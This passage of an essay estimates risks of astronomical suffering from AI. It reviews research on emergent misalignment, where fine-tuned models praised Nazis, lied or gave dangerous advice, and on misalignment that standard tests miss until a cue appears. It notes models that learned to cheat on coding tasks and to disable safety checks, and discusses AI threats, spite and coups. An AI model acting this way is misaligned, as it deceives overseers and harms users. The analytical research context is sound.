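The newer evidence involves no sign error. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. In the training data, users asked for programming help, and the assistant returned code with security holes without warning them. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated things, such as how to make money quickly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent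 misalignment.

The original experiment had two control groups. One trained on the same requests with secure code. The other trained on the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment when malice is the best explanation for why an assistant would write it.

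In the usual test, a second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold excludes most gibberish.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) trained four open models with roughly 8 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, the rate never exceeded 0.42%.

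Insecure code has a weaker effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 13 datasets. The models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions, though broader tests still found more discrimination. Susceptibility varied between models from 0.001 to 0.565, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result. The two newest models had the lowest values, which may be good news, but the researchers suspect that the training method they used had little effect on the most resistant model because of its unusual architecture.

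Emergent misalignment may not require malicious data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on toilet humour. About 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another group's experiment with deliberately bad code. If harmless but odd data can cause misalignment, some emergent misalignment may come from disturbing the assistant's usual character, and it would be misleading to call that a reversal of its values.

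### The villains were already in the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Researchers can interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The team compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training, selected the 1,000 whose activity had grown most, and tested what happened when they turned each one up or down.

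Ten of these features strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down made misaligned models behave better. Several of the others were about sarcasm. The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice makes the villains more active because they are likely to give it. Villains also do many other bad things, so the misbehaviour spreads.

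Anthropic's persona vectors achieve a similar result without an autoencoder. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers start with a plain-language description of a trait and collect the model's internal activity for two contrasting groups of responses. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' averages. Adding it to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also measure it to monitor the model for unwanted changes.

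Vetter and colleagues confirmed that single features can have a large effect. In Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, turning up one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. The team also searched a million web documents for texts that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on questions and answers that an AI had generated from these texts reliably made a model misaligned, but training on the human-written texts themselves did not.

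Experiments that remove the persona provide more evidence that it exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a case in which blocking one direction of activity throughout a misaligned model reduced bad answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing that direction only from the changes made by fine-tuning reduced them only to 13%, so the fine-tuning apparently triggered activity that the model could already produce. According to the paper, however, the models in this research all descend from one released model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

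None of this means that good and evil are two ends of a single line. Vetter and colleagues found that some of the features best at making a model misaligned were poor at correcting the misalignment when turned down, so reversing a persona is more complicated than flipping a sign.

### What the evidence does to the estimate

An AI needs extra bits only for information it doesn't already have, so asking it for hell need not take the thousands of bits that Ruthenis argued it would. Choosing one feature out of 2.1 million takes about 21 bits. Wang and colleagues give a more direct reason to think that a model needs little information to become malicious. They also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer and never sees an example of the bad behaviour. A score carries very little information, so they concluded that general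 misalignment is "easy to specify" and perhaps already represented in the model.

This weakens the three-condition argument in two places. Once a model represents good conduct, a small change may be enough to produce the opposite, so f should be higher than it would be for a model with no such representation. Developers also may not need extreme success at alignment, because models learn a great deal about good and bad conduct from ordinary text.

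But these 21 bits select a stock character, which is a very imprecise guide to the worst possible future. Most of the harmful features that Vetter and colleagues found concern power and control. One made the model output the claim that everyone should worship it. An AI with a reversed value function would have to rank every possible future to find the worst one, and it would seek power only as a means of bringing that future about.

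Strengthening a persona makes the model play the villain more often or more intensely, but it doesn't make the persona more precise, because it adds no information about what people value. Wang and colleagues also had to limit the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Steering strongly toward their toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors.

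It is therefore better to treat the persona as a separate route to a strong dystopia:

P = v × q

Here v is the chance that the first AI too powerful to stop has a stable villainous character, and q is the chance that such a character would bring about a future nearly as bad as physically possible. With illustrative values of 0.01 for v and 0.001 for q, their product is 0.00001, a sixth of the illustrative figure for a sign flip. If q were 0.1, the product would be 0.001, about 17 times that figure. The experiments are a reason to raise v, though nobody knows by how much, and they provide little evidence about q.

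Emergent misalignment is more relevant to weak dystopias. A character who wants subjects and worship has some reason to keep people alive, but no reason to fill every galaxy with torture. If one villainous AI in ten would keep a large population in misery, and v is 0.01, the chance of a weak dystopia by this route is 0.001, a hundred times the chance of a strong one. So emergent misalignment can make both kinds of dystopia more likely and still support the view that weak ones are more probable.

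### Reading a new result

New experiments of this kind appear often, and their examples can be alarming. How much one of them should change an estimate depends on whether the behaviour was coherent, whether it was aimed at suffering, whether people caught it before deployment, and whether it survived further training.

Coherence in a single answer shows little about whether a model would behave consistently over time. If a model gives malicious answers 35% of the time, and each answer is independent, the chance of 20 in a row is less than one in a billion. An AI can't minimise human welfare over decades if it keeps returning to being helpful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was uneven across questions. Some of the damage is also a loss of coherence or ability rather than a change of character. Domingues and colleagues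 found that every model they tested became less coherent, on average across the datasets, and that the most susceptible model also scored nearly seven percentage points lower on tests of ability.

The assumption of independence may be too optimistic, though. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned without further training. Presenting harmful text as examples to follow raised the rate of misaligned replies by about 30 percentage points for financial advice and 32 for sports. One bad answer early in a long task might therefore make later ones more likely. These experiments mostly tested separate replies, and Domingues and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. A model that kept pursuing the same malicious plan through a long project, despite interruptions and changes of subject, would be much stronger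 evidence than another misaligned reply.

The aim of the behaviour is harder to establish. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues covers eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery, discrimination and invented facts, but it doesn't test whether a model prefers futures with more suffering. The results also don't look like the reversal of a single scale of values, which should make all kinds of conduct worse together. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions, 68% differed substantially on at least one of the eight kinds of misconduct.

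Some behaviour does look like an attempt to hurt the person in the conversation. Wang and colleagues describe an internal version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, that sometimes responded to people's ordinary problems by recommending suicide. That is a serious failure, but it was confined to a few narrow areas and is weak evidence of any wider goal. A more informative test would check whether a model repeatedly gives up power, money or its own survival to cause more pain, because ambition would not explain that behaviour.

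Whether people would catch the problem depends on what they look for. In most of these experiments, the researchers knew they had trained the model badly and had suitable questions ready. Wang and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The main test measured 0% misalignment, although the models had become more deceptive and more willing to disable safety checks. In the GPT-4o version, the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model that had not learned to cheat. It also became more active when only 5% of a training set was bad, even though the test still measured 0%. Monitoring such features could therefore reduce m, the chance that a flip goes unnoticed, but only if developers watch the right ones.

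The results on further training conflict. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment had almost disappeared. Training it on good health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving misalignment at 0.5%. If a bad persona is this easy to remove, it is dangerous mainly when it appears after the last round of training.

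Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on alternating good and bad financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and even protect the model against a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They consider both the misalignment and the recovery brittle.

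More worryingly, Dubiński and colleagues found that their models looked almost normal on the standard questions, but many gave bad answers when the prompt contained a cue from the training data, such as a request to format the answer as computer code.

| Training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
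| GPT-4.1: the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The models in the last row were one of the original controls and had seemed safe, so this result qualifies that finding. The third row shows that a lot of good training helps, though GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the same cue. Developers who saw only the middle column might release any of these models. Such hidden behaviour counts towards m because the fault arises in training and the usual tests miss it.

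Inoculation prompting, the best-known countermeasure, has a similar weakness. Developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that training is less likely to change the model's general character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that called it a malicious, evil assistant. This suppressed the misalignment when the model was tested without a special prompt, but bad answers returned under harmless instructions, including one that described the model as a truth-seeking AI.

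In another experiment, the training data hinted that the assistant was Hitler, and the inoculating instruction told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Some of the resulting models later claimed to be Hitler even when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. Their behaviour depended more on the instruction's wording than on whether it required or prohibited the behaviour.

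Inoculation works better when a model trains on its own answers. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia, training GPT-4.1 this way reduced its misaligned answers from 21.6% to 11.6% when the original instruction was present, and eliminated them under the harmless variations the team tried. It helped another model much less. Developers who use this method still need to test for misalignment with prompts that resemble their training data.

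## Estimating extreme suffering from threats, war and cruel rulers

An AI can cause extreme suffering without an error in its goals. It might use suffering as leverage in a dispute, or a cruel person might order it to cause suffering. Baumann counts both as agential s-risks. Neither requires a sign flip or a villainous persona, so the products calculated so far don't include them.

### Why an AI might threaten to create suffering

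Suppose two superintelligent AIs share the reachable universe. One is aligned and cares about people, and the other cares only about making paperclips. The paperclip AI wants a planet that the aligned AI controls. It could offer a trade, but it could also threaten to simulate a billion people in agony unless it gets the planet.

A paperclip AI could threaten to cause suffering without hating anyone. The threat gives it leverage because an aligned AI cares a great deal about suffering and the paperclip AI doesn't care at all. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether groups with different values could share a good future, gives a similar example with two people. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

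Let p be the chance that the target gives in, G the value of what the threatener demands, and C the cost of carrying out the threat. If the threatener always keeps its word, the threat pays on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (G + C). If the planet is worth 100 and the simulations cost 50, p has to be above one third. If they cost only 1, anything above 1 in 101 will do. So where simulated minds are cheap to run, threats can be worth making even against an opponent that almost never gives in.

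Once the aligned AI has refused, the paperclip AI would use resources and gain nothing by torturing people. If it decided afresh at every step, it would not carry out the threat, and an opponent that knew this would ignore it. To be believed, the paperclip AI has to bind itself in advance, perhaps by giving the decision to a program it cannot stop. Having a reputation to protect in later disputes might also make its threat credible.

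Threateners therefore carry out threats mostly when one side has misjudged the other. For example, the paperclip AI may have expected the aligned AI to surrender, or the aligned AI may have thought the paperclip AI was bluffing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* similarly explains harmful conflict in general as a gamble by agents who are unsure how the other side bargains.

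All this requires a multipolar world, one in which several powerful AIs or AI-backed groups coexist. An AI that controls everything has nobody to threaten, unless it meets aliens. At least one of the AIs also has to care about suffering, or threats to cause it won't work, so partial success at alignment increases this danger. The danger also grows with the number of AIs. If each has an independent 5% chance of being unable to cooperate, the chance that at least one of ten is unable to is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

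### The 0.1% to 10% estimate

*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* puts numbers on this danger. It guesses that a multipolar takeoff, in which several AIs become very powerful during the same period, has a probability of about 90%, and that s-risks are 1% to 10% as likely as that. Multiplying gives

0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

The post's overall range, 0.1% to 10%, has almost the same top as the product, but its bottom is nine times lower. To get down to 0.1%, one would have to assume that the chance of a multipolar takeoff is only 10%, or that s-risks are about one nine-hundredth as likely as such takeoffs. The post doesn't derive the wider range, which is best read as a margin for error around the product. The range covers only the time until shortly after superintelligence arrives, so it excludes later risks, such as a war between galaxies a million years from then.

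The 90% estimate was based on progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which seemed slow enough to suggest a takeoff lasting months or years, giving several developers time to keep up. The 1% to 10% estimate was based on the idea that a single failure of coordination can start a war. Even if most AIs cooperate well, one uncooperative AI could ruin things, and it might need only 1% of the others' power to do so.

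That is a reasonable argument for expecting conflict, but a war is not in itself an s-risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a multipolar world, a 30% chance that such a world has a serious conflict, a 20% chance that the conflict involves threats to create suffering, a 30% chance that somebody carries out the threat, and a 30% chance that the resulting suffering reaches an astronomical scale. Multiplying these gives about 0.5%. The figures are invented, but they show how several moderate doubts can put the estimate below the product but still well inside the wider range.

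Baumann is more sceptical. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* he doubts that threats give us a special reason to expect extreme outcomes, because large-scale threats seem very unlikely to materialise. He gives no number and little argument beyond noting that people can tell plausible stories about other supercatastrophes too. His view is hard to reconcile with 9%, but many people would call 0.5% very unlikely, and some would say the same of 1%.

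The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk *S-risks* considered it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI whose final goal was to create suffering. It treated conflict as a more plausible route because conflict can cause suffering that every party dislikes. It gave an example from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man wants an uploaded woman to work as a virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up her time so that she endures months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. He gets no pleasure from this and only wants her to comply.

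### Whether an AI can make threats pointless by refusing

The LessWrong user who dismissed worst-case hell in a reply also expected an aligned AI to follow a decision theory, a rule for choosing actions, that never gives in to threats. Another AI would then gain nothing by threatening to torment simulated people unless it was given a planet, so it wouldn't make the threat.

In the formula, this sets p to 0, so no threat with C above 0 is worth making. This holds if the threatener knows that p is 0 and cares only about the planet. But if G is 100 and C is 1, a threatener who sees even a 2% chance of surrender should still make the threat. The policy therefore needs a level of credibility that few policies have.

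Timing is another problem for a policy of refusing threats. In a dispute, whoever makes a binding commitment first can force the other side to choose between yielding and disaster. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit before they know much about each other, which is called a commitment race. A paperclip AI that has already bound itself to punish every refusal can't back out when it learns that the aligned AI always refuses. If the aligned AI refuses no matter who committed first, opponents gain nothing by hurrying, but this only deters those who realize it before they commit, and an AI in a race has little time to work that out.

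It may be unclear who is threatening whom. Suppose two AIs both want a galaxy and disagree about how to split it fairly. Each may see its own demand as fair and the other's as extortion. If both follow a rule of never yielding to extortion, that rule can lead them to war.

Mistakes also matter, since developers may fail to train the policy into the AI, or the AI may misread a message. An aligned AI may also obey people who give in to threats more easily than it would. If its overseers see the simulated victims and order it to hand over the planet, its decision theory won't help, and an opponent who expects this will make the threat.

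Refusing to give in won't deter an AI or a person who enjoys carrying out the threat, because C is then negative and making the threat benefits them even when p is 0. Refusal also protects only those who practise it. Forethought points out that people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody ever carries out a threat. It also doubts that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone.

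So a firm policy of refusal should make threats rarer, perhaps much rarer, but it does not help the victims when someone carries out a threat anyway.

### Making failed bargaining less terrible

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive for threats or to limit the damage when bargaining breaks down.

Threat-resistant bargaining changes how the parties divide the available resources. A common rule gives each side what it would have without a deal, plus half of the gains from making one. If two AIs can share 100 units and would otherwise get nothing, each receives 50. If the paperclip AI commits to doing 40 units of harm to the aligned AI should the talks fail, and would lose 10 units itself by doing so, the no-deal outcome becomes −10 for the paperclip AI and −40 for the aligned AI. The gains from a deal rise to 150, and under the same rule the paperclip AI receives 65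 units and the aligned AI 35. The paperclip AI therefore gains 15 units from the threat without carrying it out.

A threat-resistant rule would ignore harm that a party would do only for leverage, so the split would stay at 50 each. Such a rule is hard to apply because both sides have to accept it and agree on which actions are threats and which are ordinary refusals to cooperate. A commenter on the LessWrong question said that work on the subject by a user called Diffractor felt like the most important s-risk work they had ever seen, though they hadn't evaluated it thoroughly.

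Surrogate goals redirect threats rather than prevent them. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann introduced the idea of giving an agent an extra, meaningless goal as a "honeypot" for threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob is unharmed.

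In the planet example, the aligned AI might care as much about the paperclip AI wasting some energy as about a billion people in agony. For this to work, wasting the energy has to be as bad for the paperclip AI as carrying out the torture, and the paperclip AI has to believe that the aligned AI really cares about the waste. The paperclip AI would then be indifferent between the two threats, so it might still choose torture. To make it prefer the energy threat, the aligned AI could be slightly less willing to give in to the torture threat. But an opponent that overlooked the surrogate goal might then threaten torture, meet more resistance and carry out the threat.

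A surrogate goal takes nothing away from the threatener, who therefore has less reason to resist it than a policy of refusing every demand. A surrogate goal also doesn't require anyone to work out who would have won the dispute.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build this behaviour into language models, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning worked best, and a three-step procedure came close. The model first checks whether a message contains a threat to burn money, then translates any such threat into the ordinary one, and finally answers the translation in a fresh context that doesn't reveal that the real threat was harmless.

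The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models. But the tests used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed only two responses, giving in or not. They also measured only how the target of a threat behaves, not whether a threatener would trust the surrogate goal and threaten that instead. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as an obstacle, because neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the other finds each threat.

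Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the dispute would have gone. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. In each cell, the first pair of numbers shows the payoffs to players 1 and 2 in the original game, and the second pair shows their payoffs after the improvement.

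| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 becomes −2, −2 | 5, 1 becomes 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 becomes 3, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 4, 4 |

Before driving, each player writes "dare" or "swerve", and they have already promised what to do for each combination. The promises include another option, in which player 2 concedes, giving player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never choose this alone. But if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 units to player 2, so they end up with 5 and 3.

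If both write "dare", they draw lots between a real crash and a double swerve. An average of −2 means a crash 5 times in 12, so the improvement cuts the risk of disaster by more than half but doesn't remove it.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives don't change. In both versions, daring is the better choice only if the other player swerves more than five times in six. The players should therefore write on paper whatever they would have done on the road, though they may disagree completely about what that is. If both expect to win the original game, neither will accept a coin toss over who swerves. Both can still accept the new game, because no outcome in it is worse for either player than the same outcome in the original.

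*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to computer programs that bargain for their owners. The programs first compute the outcome of their default strategies. If that outcome would be a wasteful conflict, they replace it with one that is better for both, a step called renegotiation.

These schemes depend on promises that the players can't break, and AIs on the brink of war may not trust each other enough to make them. The schemes also require the players to share an interest in avoiding the worst outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can sell an outside party a contract tied to the result, safe improvements exist in almost every game that isn't constant-sum (in a constant-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss). Two AIs dividing the universe might have no outside party to sell to. The Center on Long-Term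 Risk spent part of 2025 drafting policies for AI companies that would make future AIs more likely to use these schemes, and studying when such efforts might backfire.

### Spiteful AI

An agent that fully valued its opponent's losses would turn every dispute into a constant-sum game, leaving nothing to bargain over. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Spite in this sense includes a general wish to harm others, vengefulness, and hatred of a particular group.

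Even mild spite can tip an AI into war. Suppose that two AIs can split 100 units evenly, or fight a war that destroys 40 of them and leaves the other 60 to the winner. One AI has a 70% chance of winning. If it is merely selfish, it prefers 50 units in peace to an average of 42 in war. If it also subtracts s times whatever its opponent gets, it prefers war when

42 − 18 × s > 50 − 50 × s

which is true for any s above 0.25. It doesn't have to hate its opponent as much as it loves itself. A quarter as much is enough.

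The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways training might select for spite. A spiteful agent may win concessions because others believe it will accept heavy losses in a fight. Harming competitors may directly raise an AI's score if training rewards the highest-ranked agent. An AI may also copy people who retaliate when it does them no good. Finally, it may generalise badly from training that contained only a little pressure towards spite. For example, agents might learn to cooperate because each would punish any defection harshly and forever. If none of them defects during training, no agent carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its excess.

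Developers already train language models in some of these conditions. *SPIRAL* (2025) improves a model's reasoning by having it play zero-sum language games against itself. This shows that models are exposed to the pressure, but not that they become spiteful as a result. The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether training on constant-sum games makes models spiteful, but it had not published the results when it reviewed its work for 2025.

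*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins et al., 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning can make language models mirror human antisocial behaviour. The dark triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends). The triad leaves out sadism, the trait that matters most here. The result makes it more plausible that training could give an AI a ruthless character, but provides little evidence about whether the AI would want others to suffer.

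Removing zero-sum games from training, or rewarding absolute rather than relative performance, might be an easy way to reduce an AI's spite, and it could help even if alignment fails. Center on Long-Term Risk isn't confident that this would work on a misaligned AI. It also thinks opponents might offer worse deals to an aligned AI that is less spiteful, but expects this effect to be fairly small.

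### Cruel people with obedient AI

In the argument about sign flips, a strong dystopia required alignment to succeed and an accident to then reverse the AI's goals. A cruel ruler could cause one without an accident. If alignment works, a sadist could have an AI that faithfully carries out his aim of making people suffer. Safeguards that keep an AI's goals from flipping won't stop him, because the AI is working as he intended.

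Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, ask readers to imagine that Hitler or Stalin had aligned AI and had become immortal through mind uploading. In the past, cruel rulers died, lost wars or depended on people who could turn against them. A ruler with this technology might face none of those limits on his sadism.

Althaus and Baumann define malevolence by the dark triad plus sadism. Malevolent people may be more common among leaders than in the general population, because narcissism and Machiavellianism often come with an obsession with power and may help people get it. The most dangerous would have enough self-control to hide these traits, so interviews and questionnaires probably wouldn't identify them. Cruel leaders presided over some of the worst atrocities, but Althaus and Baumann caution that extremist ideology and political instability may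 explain much of the harm, and that historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did terrible things. They say the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader long-term risk factors, such as war and totalitarianism, is fairly weak.

Newer work concerns how somebody might get that much control. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarises Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's analysis of AI-enabled coups. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader rather than to an institution, or give them loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Forethought suggests requiring AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and buying military AI from several providers.

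Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that AI reliably obeys whoever controls it, a 0.05 chance that one person or clique then gains lasting control of the world, a 0.1 chance that those in control are malevolent, and a 0.1 chance that they use their power for torture on an astronomical scale. The product is 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000, about four times the illustrative figure for a sign flip. The 0.1 for malevolence is higher than it would be for a random person because people who seize the world aren't a random sample. It would be right if 1% of people were malevolent and they were ten times as common among successful usurpers as in the general population.

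Trying to reduce the danger from cruel rulers can increase the danger from threats. Spreading power across several countries or companies makes it harder for one tyrant to take complete control, but it also creates a multipolar world in which threats are possible. Concentrating power has the opposite effects. Which approach is worse depends partly on whether the competing AIs can learn to bargain safely.

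### How much of the future each route would fill

A threatener wants to use as few resources as possible on a threat, so a failed threat would usually cause intense suffering in a small part of the universe. A threat also requires another party with something worth taking, so the threatener doesn't control everything. Even if it used all its own resources for torture, the result would normally be a weak dystopia, unless it then conquered the rest and kept torturing with those resources too.

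Forethought argues that if bad things weigh more than good ones, or take far fewer resources to produce, threats that are carried out could destroy most of the future's value even if they use only a small fraction of resources.

War would mostly fall short of the limit too, because armies would need their resources for fighting. After winning, a spiteful AI that wanted revenge on particular enemies would eventually run out of them. If it instead valued harm to others for its own sake, it could create new victims and devote every galaxy to them, which would be a strong dystopia. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that this unconditional spite is rare in humans.

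Most cruel rulers have also wanted other things, such as glory, obedience and comfort. Even an immortal sadist could watch only a limited number of victims, and he might leave most of the universe empty or fill it with monuments to himself. To create a strong dystopia, he would have to order his AI to cause as much suffering as possible, including suffering he would never see. If only 1 in 100 of the torturing rulers in the example gave that order, the probability would fall from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 400,000.

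## Estimating the harm from alignment that almost succeeds

An AI could also fill the future with suffering while trying to do something good. Brian Tomasik argues this in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He calls such an outcome a near miss, meaning alignment that is mostly right but wrong in a way that causes great suffering. Safety engineers use the same phrase for an event that could have caused harm but didn't.

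An AI that cares only about paperclips has little reason to create minds. If its goals were closer to human ones, it would have a reason to create people, animals or similar beings. But it might be wrong about what makes their lives good, and Tomasik thinks many such AIs could plausibly cause much more suffering than the paperclip AI.

He gives an everyday example from 2016, when hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A campaign aide asked the IT staff about it, and one of them replied that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password immediately. The staffer later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The reply did harm because it was almost correct, since either a correct reply or gibberish would have kept the hackers out.

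Kindness to animals can go wrong in a similar way. Some Buddhists buy captive birds to release them, and hunters have waited nearby to catch the birds and sell them again. If nobody cared about animals, this trade wouldn't exist. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he isn't sure the same will be true of a powerful AI.

### Which bin a near miss falls into

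Tomasik's simplest example is an exact sign flip, which leads to a strong dystopia. He considers his other example, MisconfiguredMinds, slightly more realistic. In it, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The minds it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than after a sign flip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

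This would be a weak dystopia if enough of the minds were miserable. If one good life makes up for one bad life, more than half of the minds have to be miserable, but if it takes nine good lives, more than a tenth is enough. Below that threshold, the same mistake leads to Conscious Meh or something better.

The harm also depends on which kind of mind the AI simulates. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by Tomasik's admittedly crude estimate, an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If a cow's suffering counts a tenth as much as a person's, a universe of miserable cows would be 2.8 times as bad as one of miserable people. Teaching the AI to care about animals could therefore make this near miss worse.

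The LessWrong post *Pessimistic Shard Theory* describes an AI with drives to stop people from dying, make diamonds and gain power. The AI notices that people without arms and legs get into fewer fights and jump off fewer bridges, and that removing their limbs would also help it get more diamonds and power. So it removes everyone's limbs, and none of its goals depend on whether people are happy afterwards.

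That is a weak dystopia even if people occupy only one planet and diamonds fill the rest of the universe. If the AI kept ten billion people in this state for a billion years, they would live through 10¹⁹ years of misery in total. That is more than two million times the 4 × 10¹² years that all humans born so far have lived, assuming about 10¹¹ people and an average of 40 years each.

Other near misses may not be dystopias. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that has every human value except a preference for novelty, and so would repeat the same "best" day forever. The page calls this a catastrophe, but if the day is pleasant for everyone in it, the future probably belongs in Pretty Good. The harm from a near miss depends heavily on which value is missing, because novelty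 can only fall to zero, while pain can make a life much worse than no life at all.

### The alignment curve

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. His curve plots near-miss risk against the amount of alignment research humanity does. With no research, the AI's goals have nothing to do with human values, so the risk is close to zero. With perfect research, the AI is fully aligned and there is no near miss. The risk peaks somewhere between these extremes, and more research could raise or lower it depending on which side of the peak we are on.

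A simple model gives the same shape. Let c be the chance that an AI cares enough about people or other minds to have some of them around, and let w be the chance that such an AI gets their welfare so wrong that the result is worse than nothing. Then

chance of a weak dystopia = c × w

As alignment improves, c rises and w falls. If c rises steadily from 0 to 1 while w falls from 1 to 0 at the same pace, their product starts at zero, peaks at 25% halfway and returns to zero. The real curve could be lopsided, with its peak anywhere. The next table uses invented values of c and w for four levels of success.

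| Alignment success | c | w | Extinction | Weak dystopia | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: goals unrelated to human ones | 0.01 | 0.5 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Partial: a few human-like drives | 0.3 | 0.5 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Nearly complete: most human values | 0.8 | 0.1 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Complete, as far as anyone can tell | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 98% |

"Good" here only means no worse than an empty universe. The table leaves out strong dystopias and any suffering that an AI indifferent to minds might create as a by-product of its other goals.

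Moving from the first row to the second makes a weak dystopia and a good outcome each 30 times as likely. Moving from the second row to the third nearly halves the chance of a weak dystopia.

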